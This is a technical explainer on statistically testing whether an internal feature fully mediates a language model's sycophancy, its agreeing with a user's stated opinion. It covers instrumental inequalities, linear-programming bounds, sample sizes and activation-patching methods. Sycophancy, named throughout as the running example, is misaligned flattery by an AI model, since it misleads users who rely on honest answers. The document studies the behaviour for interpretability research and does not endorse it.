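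This requires more knowledge than the guessing bound does, because someone must have located the feature in other runs to learn these probabilities. Dawid and colleagues also assume that no hidden common cause affects any two steps in the chain. In this example, reading the feature in the logged conversation itself could raise the lower limit to at most two-thirds. If the effect instead passed through an endless chain of features, each affecting the next in the same way, finding that all of them were on would raise the lower limit only from 50% to 58%.

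## Do any inequalities survive when activations are continuous?

The tests so far need a mediator with a limited number of values, but a real activation varies continuously. The "user's view" feature might have strength 0.31 on one prompt and 0.74 on the next. Pearl's proof of the instrumental inequality fails for such a feature at its last step, which relies on a probability being at most 1. A continuous feature has zero probability of taking any exact value, so the proof would have to use its probability density instead, and a density has no upper limit. For example, a feature spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.31 has a density of 100 there.

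Pearl conjectured in the same 1995 paper that no other constraint replaces the inequality when the feature is continuous, because full mediation can then produce every possible P(M, Y | Z), even if the data seem to point strongly to a direct effect.

### How a hidden variable can encode the cue

Suppose each prompt has a hidden number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network works as follows.

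1. Without the user's opinion, the feature's strength equals U.
2. With the opinion, the strength is U + 0.5, or U − 0.5 if that sum would be 1 or more.
3. The model agrees with the user if the feature's strength differs from U, and disagrees if it equals U.

The feature fully mediates the opinion's effect, because U is fixed for any given prompt and the answer then depends only on the feature's strength. But an experimenter who records only the cue, feature and answer sees what looks like an overwhelming direct effect. The feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 with or without the opinion, so the opinion seems to do nothing to the feature, yet the model always agrees when the opinion is present and never when it is absent.

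The feature's strength M alone gives no information about the cue Z, but M and U together determine Z exactly. In Pearl's version, which he credits to Steffen Lauritzen, the cue can take any value between 0 and 1, and M is the sum of Z and U, minus 1 if the total passes 1. The network can therefore influence the answer through M in any way that it could have through a direct effect of Z.

An on/off feature can't always carry such a code. If it is on in 60% of prompts with the opinion and 60% of the same prompts without it, it must be on in both versions of at least 20% of them, where the feature's value can't be used to tell which cue was present. A continuous feature doesn't have to overlap in this way, because it could take a different value under each cue in every prompt.

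### What the proof settles

Pearl reported that Huy Cao had proved the conjecture for cues with countably many values, such as an opinion that is either present or absent. Gunsilius proved the general case in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2019). The main condition is that, for almost every cue setting, no single value of M has positive probability. The cue and the answer can be of any kind, and there is no restriction on U or on how the variables affect one another, except that the cue must be independent of U. Under these conditions, no test based on P(M, Y | Z) can reject false claims of full mediation more often than it is allowed to reject true ones, even with infinite data.

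The theorem doesn't cover experiments that set the feature, so an experimenter can still set it to the same strength with and without the opinion and compare the answers. But the limits that connect recorded frequencies to do(M=m) no longer rule anything out, because the recorded frequency of any exact strength is zero. Paired runs without an intervention also become much weaker evidence. If adding the opinion raises the feature's strength from 0.31 to 0.32 and the answer changes, someone could always attribute the new answer to the extra 0.01.

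Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a digital computer, which stores each activation with limited precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. But this hardly helps in practice, because so few prompts share a value that a test has almost no usable data.

The problem is worse if the proposed mediator is a whole layer's state instead of one feature. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last position in the text. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts that produced the same state. Such a state identifies the whole prompt, including whether it contains the opinion, so no U is needed to decode it. Two prompts can still give the same value for a single feature, which is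 only a summary of the state.

### Thresholds that refute true claims

If we make a continuous activation binary by choosing a threshold and calling the feature "on" above it, a true claim can fail the test.

Suppose the feature has three levels, 0, 1 and 2. In 70% of prompts, adding the opinion raises the feature from 1 to 2, and the model agrees only at level 2. In the other 30%, the feature stays at 0 and the model never agrees. The opinion affects the answer only through the feature. But if "on" means level 1 or above, the feature in the 70% is on both with and without the opinion, while the answer changes from disagreement to agreement. The instrumental sum for "on" is then 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, above the limit of 1. The test would imply a direct effect in at least 40% of prompts, although no prompt has one.

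A threshold at level 2 would have avoided this, but in other cases the higher threshold fails. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) gives an example in which the cue moves half the population from level 0 to 1 and a quarter from 1 to 2, while the last quarter stays at 2. The outcome is 1 at both upper levels. With the threshold at level 2, adding the cue raises the share with "off" and outcome 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. This violates the monotone inequality, although the cue never lowers anyone's level and affects the outcome only through the level. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Sun, 2021) likewise shows that merging some levels of a treatment may make a valid instrument invalid.

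*The impact of coarsening an exposure on partial identifiability* (2024) shows that merging levels 1 and 2 is harmless if, for each value of U, the ratio of level 1 to level 2 is the same whatever the cue. Researchers can't check this directly because they don't observe U. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (2021) tries a simpler check with the data on whether growing up near a college affects earnings only through education. It splits people at 16 years of education, then compares the exact number of years within each group between people who grew up near a college and people who didn't. The distributions were similar, which the paper presents as support for the split.

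Similar distributions are reassuring but not sufficient, because the coding trick also works with two levels instead of a continuum. Suppose the opinion moves half of all prompts from level 1 to level 2, and the model agrees on these only at level 2. It moves the other half from level 2 to level 1, and the model agrees on those only at level 1. Half the prompts are at each level with or without the opinion, so the distributions are identical. Yet the on/off feature is always on and every answer changes, which gives an instrumental sum of 2, the largest possible.

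Grouping the values of the answer doesn't cause this problem. Kwon and Roth show that if full mediation satisfies the inequalities for a detailed outcome, it also satisfies them for any grouping of that outcome. After grouping, the test may miss some violations.

### Bins that leave nothing to test

Narrower bins reduce the risk of a false refutation, because the feature varies less within each bin. But the test can detect a direct effect only in prompts that stay in the same bin, and fewer prompts do so when the bins are narrow.

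For example, suppose the feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 without the opinion, and the opinion raises it by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows what share of prompts must have stayed in the same bin, given only the number of prompts in each bin with and without the opinion.

| Equal-width bins | Must stay, if the opinion never lowers the feature | Must stay, with no such assumption |
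|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% |

With three or more bins, no bin's shares with and without the opinion add up to more than 100%, so the instrumental inequality must hold here whatever the model answers.

Monotonicity preserves more of the test, but a cue that strongly affects the feature still moves most prompts out of narrow bins. The number of bins should depend on how far the feature can move without changing the answer. Choosing that number after seeing which choice leads to rejecting the claim would defeat the purpose of the test.

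### Assumptions about how the feature behaves

Gunsilius's proof allows wildly irregular relationships between the cue, the feature and the answer. Ruling some of these out can make full mediation testable again.

Monotonicity, the assumption that the opinion never lowers the feature, rules out the code in the first example, where the opinion raises the feature in half the prompts and lowers it in the other half. Under this assumption, if the opinion leaves the feature's distribution unchanged, it can't have changed the feature in any prompt, so under full mediation it can't have changed any answers either. But if the opinion raises the whole distribution, even slightly, it could have raised the feature in every prompt. Any pattern of answers is then compatible with full mediation, even under monotonicity.

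Gunsilius shows that assuming continuity restores some testable limits in principle, but he expects tests based on it to be weak in practice. His version of the assumption also limits how far the cue can move the mediator. One of his examples violates the resulting limits just because the mediator's values with and without the cue are far apart, so the violation provides little evidence of a direct effect.

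A limit on slope gives a more useful test when combined with monotonicity. Suppose the output is the model's preference between two answers, and the feature changes this preference by at most 10 logits per unit. If the opinion never lowers the feature and raises it by 0.2 on average, it can shift the average preference by at most 2 logits through the feature. If the observed average shift is 5 logits, the direct effect must average at least 3.

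A network made of smooth steps has a maximum slope over any limited range of activations, but for a large model, a guaranteed upper bound on that slope is likely to be far too high to help. An experimenter could instead set the feature to several strengths on a sample of prompts and measure the slopes, though these measurements might miss a steeper one. The test also needs to use logits rather than the final choice between answers, because that choice can flip after a tiny change in the feature and so has no useful maximum slope.

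### Assumptions about the hidden common cause

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models*, assume that U's influence is additive. The feature is a function of the cue plus noise, and under full mediation the output is a function of the feature plus noise. U may affect both noise terms. They look for a function h such that Y − h(M) has the same average at every cue setting, then check whether its whole distribution is also the same at every setting. If full mediation is true and the cue varies M enough to determine h uniquely (a condition called completeness), Y − h(M) is just the output's noise, which a randomised cue can't affect.

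This test can't detect a direct effect that is a linear function of the cue's effect on the feature. With only two cue settings, every additive direct effect has this form, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The original sycophancy experiment would therefore need a graded cue, such as no opinion, a tentative opinion and a confident one. If these raise the feature by 0, 1 and 3 units, the test would still miss direct effects of 0, 2 and 6 points but might detect effects of 0, 2 and 3. Adding more settings doesn't help if the cue's effect on the feature and its direct effect are both linear in the cue.

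More complicated relationships need more cue settings. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Limited Exogenous Variation* (2018) finds, for a related class of models, that a discrete instrument needs at least as many values as the outcome formula has known functions of the treatment. Two settings could therefore identify a constant and a slope, but not an additional term for curvature.

Additivity is also hard to defend for a network. It implies that the opinion changes the feature by the same amount in every prompt, which a few paired runs could disprove. For example, a feature that responds to the user's opinion on history questions but not on arithmetic would violate it.

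Another approach is to limit how strongly U affects the answer. Suppose that at each feature strength, the agreement rate differs by at most 20 points between kinds of prompt. Under full mediation, the rates with and without the opinion at that strength are averages over the same kinds of prompt, possibly in different proportions, so they can't be more than 20 points apart. This limit applies even when the feature is continuous. Assuming only that U has few values doesn't help much, because two were enough in the example where the opinion swaps levels 1 and 2.

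For a varied set of prompts, 20 points is probably too optimistic, since a model may always agree on some questions and never on others. The assumption is more plausible when an experimenter repeats one prompt many times and U is only the random choice of words in the model's reasoning, though even then one early word might decide the answer.

### Features with a real off state

Some features need fewer assumptions because they are exactly zero on many prompts. This can happen when a feature is read after a step, found in many networks, that replaces negative numbers with zero. Gunsilius's theorem doesn't apply to such a feature, because zero has positive probability. The inequality for "off" remains valid without a threshold, since all the prompts in that group have the same value. In tables A and B, the violations occurred with the feature off. If "off" there means exactly zero, both violations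 remain however much the positive strengths vary, though the one in table B still depends on the assumption that the opinion never turns the feature off.

Other features might be only nearly on/off, with most strengths close to 0 or 1. Small differences within each cluster could then change some answers, so the test needs an allowance for them, like the 10% in the earlier discussion of crude measurement. An experimenter who can set the feature could estimate this allowance by varying its strength across the "off" cluster on a sample of prompts. If the answer changes in only 3% of them, and the sample resembles the original prompts, these small differences can't explain table B, where the answer must change in at least 20% of the prompts whose feature stays off.

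## How are the inequalities found for larger circuits and tested on finite data?

Each inequality so far came from an argument about one graph, so a circuit with two features in a row would need a new argument. But when every measured variable takes finitely many values, a computer can run the test without a new argument and can also find which inequality the data violate.

### Sixteen types of prompt

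For a given prompt, an on/off feature can respond to the opinion in four ways: it is always off, always on, on only with the opinion, or on only without it. Under full mediation, the answer can also respond to the feature in four ways: the model never agrees, always agrees, agrees only when the feature is on, or agrees only when it is off. Every prompt therefore belongs to one of 4 × 4 = 16 response types. The hidden common cause U can have any number of values, but its only effect is to determine a prompt's type. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, credit this idea to Balke and Pearl (1994) and extend it to every causal graph whose measured variables are discrete.

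The only unknowns are the shares of prompts that belong to each type. They can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and each frequency in the data is the sum of some of them. The data are compatible with full mediation if and only if some set of shares gives the right sums. For table B, the earlier explanation with 8% defiers is one such set:

| Feature | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | Never agrees | 0.22 |
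| Always off | Always agrees | 0.10 |
| Always on | Never agrees | 0.10 |
| Always on | Always agrees | 0.22 |
| On only with the opinion | Agrees only when the feature is on | 0.28 |
| On only without the opinion | Always agrees | 0.08 |

For example, without the opinion, the feature is off and the model disagrees on the prompts in the first and fifth rows. Their shares add up to 0.50, as in table B.

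Finding such shares is a linear programme, which means that the unknowns appear only in weighted sums. Standard software either finds a solution or proves that none exists. Table A has no solution, because adding the equations for the two frequencies that violate Pearl's inequality, 0.7 and 0.5, would require the 16 shares to total at least 1.2, and they must total 1. Whenever a linear programme has no solution, some weighted sum of its equations gives a contradiction like this one, so the software can also return the inequality that the data violate.

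Monotonicity rules out the four types in which the opinion turns the feature off, including the one in the last row of the solution above. No mix of the remaining 12 types fits table B.

To find the smallest direct effect that fits the data, we let the answer depend on the opinion as well as the feature. Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings*, count 16 possible response patterns for an outcome with two on/off causes, which gives 4 × 16 = 64 types. The software minimises the total share of prompts whose type includes a direct effect of the opinion. The minimum is 20% of prompts for table A and, under monotonicity, 8% for table B. The earlier arguments gave the same minimums. The software also returns shares that achieve them, so no valid argument could prove a higher minimum.

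### Mediators with many states

If a variable has *a* possible values and its causes have *b* possible combinations of values, it can respond to them in *a* to the power *b* ways. A ten-state mediator can therefore respond to the opinion in 10² = 100 ways, and the answer can respond to the mediator in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, for 102,400 types in total. If the opinion can also affect the answer directly, there are about 105 million types.

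Many of these types produce identical data. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) shrinks its linear programmes by grouping types that are the same for both the data and the question. We can do the same here, since a type affects the data only through the mediator's state and the answer, each with and without the opinion. If the mediator stays in one of its ten states, there are two possible answers, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 groups. If it moves between states, there are 90 possible moves and four possible pairs of answers, which gives 90 × 4 = 360 groups, for a total of 380.

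Deriving a general formula is harder than testing a single dataset. In *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds*, Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues (2026) prove that for the instrumental graph, any sharp formula for the average effect needs a number of terms that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Kwon and Roth's inequality is short to write, but it applies to every set of answers, and 20 possible answers form about a million sets. Kwon and Roth's linear programme avoids listing these sets by adding one unknown for each combination of answer and mediator state.

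### Several independent hidden causes

Suppose someone claims that the opinion affects feature A, A affects feature B, and B determines the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning, one random word choice might influence both A and B, and a later, independent choice might influence both B and the answer. The probability of any combination of response types then involves a product of two unknown probabilities, one for each word choice, so the equations become polynomials.

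Polynomials are harder to solve because averaging two solutions may not give another solution. Suppose that in one model two hidden coins always land heads, and in another they always land tails. The coins are independent in each model, but in an equal mix of the two they always match, so they are no longer independent. Linear programming works only when mixes of solutions are also solutions.

One remedy is to merge the hidden causes into a single one that can affect every feature and the answer. This makes the problem linear again, and refuting the merged model also refutes the original, because the merged model can produce everything the original can. But it can also produce data that the original cannot. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives an example in which X affects W and W affects Y. One hidden cause affects X and W, and an independent one affects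 W and Y. Suppose W is always 0, while X and Y are each 1 half the time and always equal. The original model cannot produce this data, because with W constant, X depends only on the first hidden cause and Y only on the second. A single hidden cause of all three could make X and Y match, so merging would hide the violation.

The loss can be large. In another of Bellot's examples, where a hidden cause affects only X and W, the effect of X on Y must be between −8 and 12 percentage points. If the hidden cause can affect Y too, the range is −48 to 52.

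Duarte and colleagues' software, autobounds, works with the polynomials directly. It divides the possible models into regions and, in each one, replaces the polynomials with linear functions that lie entirely above or below them. It then discards regions that can't contain the minimum and subdivides the rest. The lower limit it reports is valid even if the user stops it early, so full mediation is false once this limit for the direct effect rises above zero. An ordinary optimiser lacks this guarantee because it improves a guess in small steps and can get stuck before it reaches the true minimum. It might report that the smallest possible direct effect is 5% when it is really zero, and so refute a true claim.

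Duarte and colleagues also simulated a trial in which some people did the opposite of what they were assigned, then analyzed the data under the false assumption that nobody did (monotonicity). Autobounds reported that no model satisfying the assumptions could fit the data. A standard estimator gave no warning and put the effect at −0.74, about twice its true value of −0.36.

These methods have practical limits. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three on/off variables and two hidden causes, where each hidden cause needs 32 states, making 1,024 combinations. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) notes that the computation required can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and that the calculation may fail to converge.

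### Testing with imaginary copies

In *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz (2018) derive inequalities for such graphs by imagining extra copies of the variables.

For example, suppose each prompt combines a topic, a tone and a format, all chosen independently. Someone claims that feature A depends only on the topic and tone, B only on the tone and format, and C only on the format and topic. The logs record only the features. Each feature is on in half of the prompts, A and B match in 90% of prompts, and so do B and C.

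Suppose a copy of A received the same tone but a newly chosen topic. The copy would match B as often as A does, because A and B share only the tone. But the copy and C would share nothing, so they would be independent and differ half the time. Whenever they differ, either the copy differs from B or B differs from C, so the rates of those two mismatches must add up to at least 50%. In the logs they add up to only 20%, so the claim is false.

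The inequality uses only frequencies from the original logs, so nobody has to build the copy. Wolfe and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the inequalities for any chosen set of copies. Adding copies can reveal more violations, but it also makes the calculation larger.

### When one linear programme is enough

Bellot's paper, from November 2026, gives an exact criterion for when a single linear programme can replace the polynomial one without losing anything. It first groups together measured variables that hidden causes connect, either directly or through a chain. For graphs with at most two hidden causes per group, one linear programme gives sharp bounds if and only if:

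- any group that the question doesn't involve could produce every pattern of data that its measured causes allow, so leaving it out loses no constraint;
- every other group has at most one hidden cause, or has two, one of which affects every variable in the group that has a measured cause;
- the question doesn't require multiplying unknown shares from different groups.

If every combination of values occurs in the data, the linear programme has no solution exactly when no model fits.

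The circuit with features A and B doesn't meet the criterion. A, B and the answer all have measured causes, but neither word choice affects all three. The original sycophancy graph does meet it if the question is how the feature affects the answer. If the question is only how often the opinion appears, the software would leave out the feature and the answer, and could return 50% even for data that violate Pearl's inequality. To test full mediation, a researcher must therefore ask about the variables it constrains. Bellot leaves open the case of three or more hidden causes in a group.

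### How many prompts a test needs

These methods treat the measured frequencies as exact, but a real experiment has sampling error. In table B, the opinion raises the share of "off, agrees" prompts from 0.10 to 0.18, which monotonicity and full mediation rule out. With n prompts in each group, the standard error of this difference of 0.08 is

√(0.10 × 0.90/n + 0.18 × 0.82/n) = √(0.2376/n).

With 100 prompts per group, the standard error is about 0.049. The difference is then 1.64 standard errors, which is at the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the test would detect the violation only about half the time. With 500 prompts per group, the detection rate would rise to about 98%.

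Wang and colleagues turn each of the four instrumental inequalities into a similar comparison between two groups. For the one that table A violates, they would compare the share of prompts with the opinion that are "off, agrees" to the share of prompts without the opinion that are anything except "off, disagrees". The inequality holds if the first share is no larger than the second, but in table A the shares are 50% and 30%. To keep the overall rate of false alarms below 5%, researchers would usually test each of the four inequalities at 1.25%. Wang and colleagues prove that testing each at 2.5% is enough, because the sums in the four inequalities always total 2, so at most two can be at their limit of 1 at once.

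Larger problems can involve hundreds of inequalities. If 100 of them were exactly at their limits and their errors were independent, testing each at 5% would give at least one false alarm more than 99% of the time. Testing each at 0.05% would reduce that chance to about 5%, but would also miss many real violations. This threshold is needlessly strict when most inequalities are far from their limits.

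The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, is generally invalid for quantities like the one in Kwon and Roth's test. The test adds up increases in frequency and ignores decreases, so if the true change is zero, chance can raise the total but never lower it.

Kwon and Roth recommend a test by Gregory Cox and Xiaoxia Shi as the default. It measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest frequencies that satisfy every inequality. Its threshold depends on how many inequalities hold with equality there, so the others don't raise it.

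In simulations based on the Saudi experiment, with 284 people, the test rejected a true claim 3% of the time and detected the violation 63% of the time. It did worse in simulations of the therapy trial in Pakistan, which assigned treatment to 40 areas rather than to individual women. With the grandmother as mediator, it rejected a true claim 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%, though this fell to 6% with 80 areas. A researcher who writes 40 question templates and flips one coin per template has the same problem, no matter how many prompts each template produces.

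As a rule of thumb, Kwon and Roth suggest at least 15 independent observations for each combination of cue, mediator and answer. The rarest combinations in table B make up 10% of their group, so the rule would require 150 prompts per group. If a ten-state mediator had a combination that occurred in 1% of prompts, the rule would require 1,500.

For more complicated graphs, Duarte and colleagues replace each frequency with a range. In one example with 1,000 observations, an estimate of 0.113 becomes the range 0.073 to 0.163. The data then refute a claim only if no frequencies within the ranges fit it. This method is cautious, so it will miss some real violations. Across 1,000 simulated datasets at each of three sample sizes, its 95% intervals contained the full range of possible effects every time.

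### Measuring how badly a claim fails

An experimenter can easily collect enough prompts to refute full mediation because of a direct effect too small to matter. Masten and Poirier (2020), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, suggest measuring how far the assumptions must be relaxed before the data no longer refute them.

Allowing either direct effects in 8% of prompts or 8% defiers is enough to account for table B. We can also relax full mediation and monotonicity together, for example by allowing direct effects in 5% of prompts and 3% defiers. Masten and Poirier call the set of smallest sufficient relaxations the falsification frontier. Here it is every pair of shares that adds up to 8%.

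The frontier doesn't show which assumption is false, even if one would need a much larger relaxation than the other. To find out, we would need other evidence, such as paired runs that show whether the opinion ever turns the feature off.

Masten and Poirier also recommend reporting the range of answers to the question of interest across the models on the frontier. A developer might ask how often the model would agree if the prompt included the opinion but the feature were off. For table B, the earlier range of 18% to 50% under full mediation widens to 18% to 58% across the frontier. The model agrees in 68% of prompts when the opinion is present and nobody suppresses the feature. So if one of these smallest relaxations is correct, suppressing the feature would reduce agreement by at least 10 percentage points.

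### Choosing the next experiment

A circuit may allow far more interventions than a researcher can run. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) choose experiments by how much they are guaranteed to narrow the range of possible answers. In one example, the question is what share of people would recover only if treated. Observational data alone allow anything from 0% to 60%. Measuring the recovery rate either when everyone is treated or when nobody is guarantees a range no wider than 50 percentage points, and measuring both guarantees a range no wider than 40.

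Finding the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But Maringgele and Etesami found that rules based only on the graph and the question could rule out 50–88% of single experiments on average as useless. They aim to narrow estimates rather than refute claims, but a researcher could choose to narrow the estimate of the direct effect's size.

Eslami (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, addresses refutation more directly and picks the intervention on which the remaining models disagree most. For table B, switching the feature on with the opinion present can't refute full mediation, because the limits on the agreement rate are the same with or without a direct effect. Switching the feature off with the opinion present is more useful, because a direct effect would allow agreement rates that full mediation rules out.

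If each experiment can split the remaining models into groups of similar size, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of models. Eslami proves this for a finite list of candidates that includes the true model. If no available intervention separates two candidates, the procedure can't determine which is right.

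## How do interpretability researchers test mediation claims now?

Interpretability researchers mostly test mediation claims by intervening. They change an internal activation, use their explanation to predict the network's output, and compare the prediction with the actual output. A correct explanation would predict the output exactly, but few explanations of trained networks do, so researchers usually report a score for how closely the predictions match the actual outputs.

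### Matched swaps

An interchange intervention starts from a hypothesised algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for sycophancy stores the answer the user favours in a single internal variable, then outputs that answer. The experimenter proposes a feature in the network that matches this variable, and runs the network on one prompt where the user favours B and another where the user favours C. They copy the feature's activation from the second run into the first, and make the same swap in the algorithm, which then outputs C. If the network still answers B, either the algorithm is wrong or the experimenter has matched its variable to the wrong part of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output.

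Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, makes many swaps at once. The experimenter replaces activations throughout the network with ones that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks how much of the model's performance remains. For example, if the explanation implies that a component responds only to whether the user gave an opinion, its activations from any two prompts with opinions should be interchangeable.

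In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues turned checks like these into statistical hypothesis tests. For six published circuits, they tested whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The hand-built circuits came close to the ideal, and those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

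### Scores on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on it.

In one half of the competition, entrants looked for circuits. The organisers scored each circuit by replacing the activations outside it with those from a second prompt that has a different right answer. Suppose the full model's logit for the first prompt's answer is 3 above its logit for the second prompt's answer, and 3 below when every component's activations come from the second prompt. If it is still 2.4 above when only the activations outside the circuit are replaced, the circuit has preserved 5.4 of the 6 logits between those two results, so its faithfulness is 0.9.

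The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), where a model must complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Bob had lunch, Bob handed the bill to" with "Ann". The organisers measured how far faithfulness was from 1 across nine circuit sizes, so a score of 0 is perfect. Random circuits scored about 0.7 on this task, while the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on all four models. On harder science questions, the best score for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, was 0.18.

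A second score is higher the more strongly a circuit favors the right answer, and it can exceed 1. The best entry for IOI in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, scored 2.43. Its circuits therefore did much better at the task than the full model, which makes them poor descriptions of the full model's behavior. Arad and colleagues suggest using the first score to explain a model and the second to find components that help it perform well.

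In the other half of the competition, entrants used interchange interventions to locate variables. When the variable was a city's country, the best new method raised accuracy in Llama 3.1 from 64% to 79% at its best layer. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, no method got above 65%. The benchmark has no pass mark, so neither figure counts as a refutation. High scores also need careful interpretation, because some entries used flexible non-linear functions to translate activations into variables, and Arad and colleagues warn that such functions may "find" a variable that the model doesn't use.

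### How interactions change a patching score

An experimenter can patch a component in two directions. They can start with the opinion in the prompt and copy in the feature's state from the run without it, which measures Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). Or they can start without the opinion and copy in the state from the run with it, which measures Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that these results differ by an interaction:

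Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)).

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For the prompt in the first section that needed both the opinion and the feature, the first direction gives an effect of 1 and the second gives 0, so the interaction is 1. Under full mediation, both directions would give the total effect, so a nonzero interaction refutes full mediation by that component if the patch is sound. But an interaction of zero doesn't confirm full mediation, because a direct effect could add to the feature's effect without interacting with it.

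Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these interactions in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the task to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Restoring one Name Mover head in a corrupted prompt has an effect of 2.58 logits, the largest of any head. Corrupting the same head in a normal prompt has an effect of only 0.29 logits, which ranks twelfth.

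Other heads show the opposite pattern. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 when the experimenter corrupts them one at a time. When the experimenter restores them instead, only one ranks that high, because the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name to detect. So keeping only the 26 highest-ranked heads would leave out different parts of the circuit depending on the direction of patching.

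The size of the problem depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI prompts with new names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Researchers often check their methods on networks compiled from short programs, but these may be misleadingly easy, since 99 of 129 such networks had no measurable interaction.

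Groups of components also interact in ways that scores for single heads can't predict. Removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 logits to this preference while the circuit is intact, but reduce it by 1.08 once the circuit is removed. Shi and colleagues had noticed something similar when they removed connections instead of heads.

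### What one patch at a time can miss

Suppose component A feeds component B, both start at 0, and B copies A unless an experimenter patches B. Let a and b be their values. One explanation is that the output equals b, so A acts only through B. A rival explanation is that the output equals b + a(b − a), so A also affects the output directly.

If the experimenter sets A to 1, B also becomes 1 and both explanations predict an output of 1. If they set B to 3 instead, A stays at 0 and both explanations predict 3. The predictions differ only when the experimenter sets both components. With A at 1 and B at 3, the first explanation predicts 3 and the second predicts 5.

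Kadu and colleagues calculate how common this problem is among explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less. If each component depends linearly on the ones before it, patching one component at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of this class untested for two components and 71% for five. If B instead depends on A through a normalisation step, which rescales activations, only terms of degree five or more can go untested. If the connection is a softmax, which turns scores into proportions, no terms can go untested.

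In 185 runs on three trained language models, no cubic interaction was completely hidden. But the connection between the two components would tend to hide one interaction, and in 171 of the runs that interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the experimenter patched both components.

Kadu and colleagues' remedy is a four-point test. Let Y(a, b) be the output when the experimenter sets A to a and B to b, and let a₀ and b₀ be their ordinary values. The test measures

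Y(a, b) − Y(a, b₀) − Y(a₀, b) + Y(a₀, b₀).

This quantity is 0 whenever B has the same effect regardless of A. In the example, it is 0 for the first explanation and 3 for the second.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with a Name Mover head as B and one of the earlier heads that steer it away from the repeated name as A. Across 256 combinations of settings, the result was typically 2.6% of the Name Mover's usual effect, though the largest deviation in a typical run was 17%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met its criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates. The plan also required a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those heads' results were too close to numerical noise to compare, so Kadu and colleagues call the finding exploratory. Ordinary patching data could not replace the test. A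 cubic model fitted to single patches predicted the four-point results with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 for guessing zero.

This is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because they measured how a head interacts with everything else that differs between two prompts, while Kadu and colleagues measured how its output combines with that of one other head. A result near zero also doesn't show that A acts only through B, since A could have a direct effect that adds to B's. Testing whether A acts only through B would mean changing A while holding B fixed, which is the equality test for setting both the cue and the feature.

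### Error guarantees for a score

Researchers often watch a score and stop collecting results when it looks good, which makes ordinary error bars too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Asiaee, gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. In this method, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average. A 95% interval excludes any value against which the gambler has multiplied their money by twenty, because the chance of ever doing that against the true value is at most 5%. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for this.

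Asiaee tested five indirect object identification (IOI) circuits, with 3 to 13 attention heads, by restoring each one in corrupted prompts. On average, the circuits recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour. For the largest circuit, 357 prompts were enough to guarantee a recovery of at least 95%. After 2,000 prompts, the margin of error was about half a percentage point.

These intervals also exclude 100%. The score for each prompt can't go above 100%, so an average of 97% means recovery was incomplete on some prompts. If the patches are sound, then strictly speaking, none of these circuits carries the whole effect. For many purposes, 97% is good enough, and an estimate of how much of the effect a circuit carries is more useful than knowing that it doesn't carry all of it.

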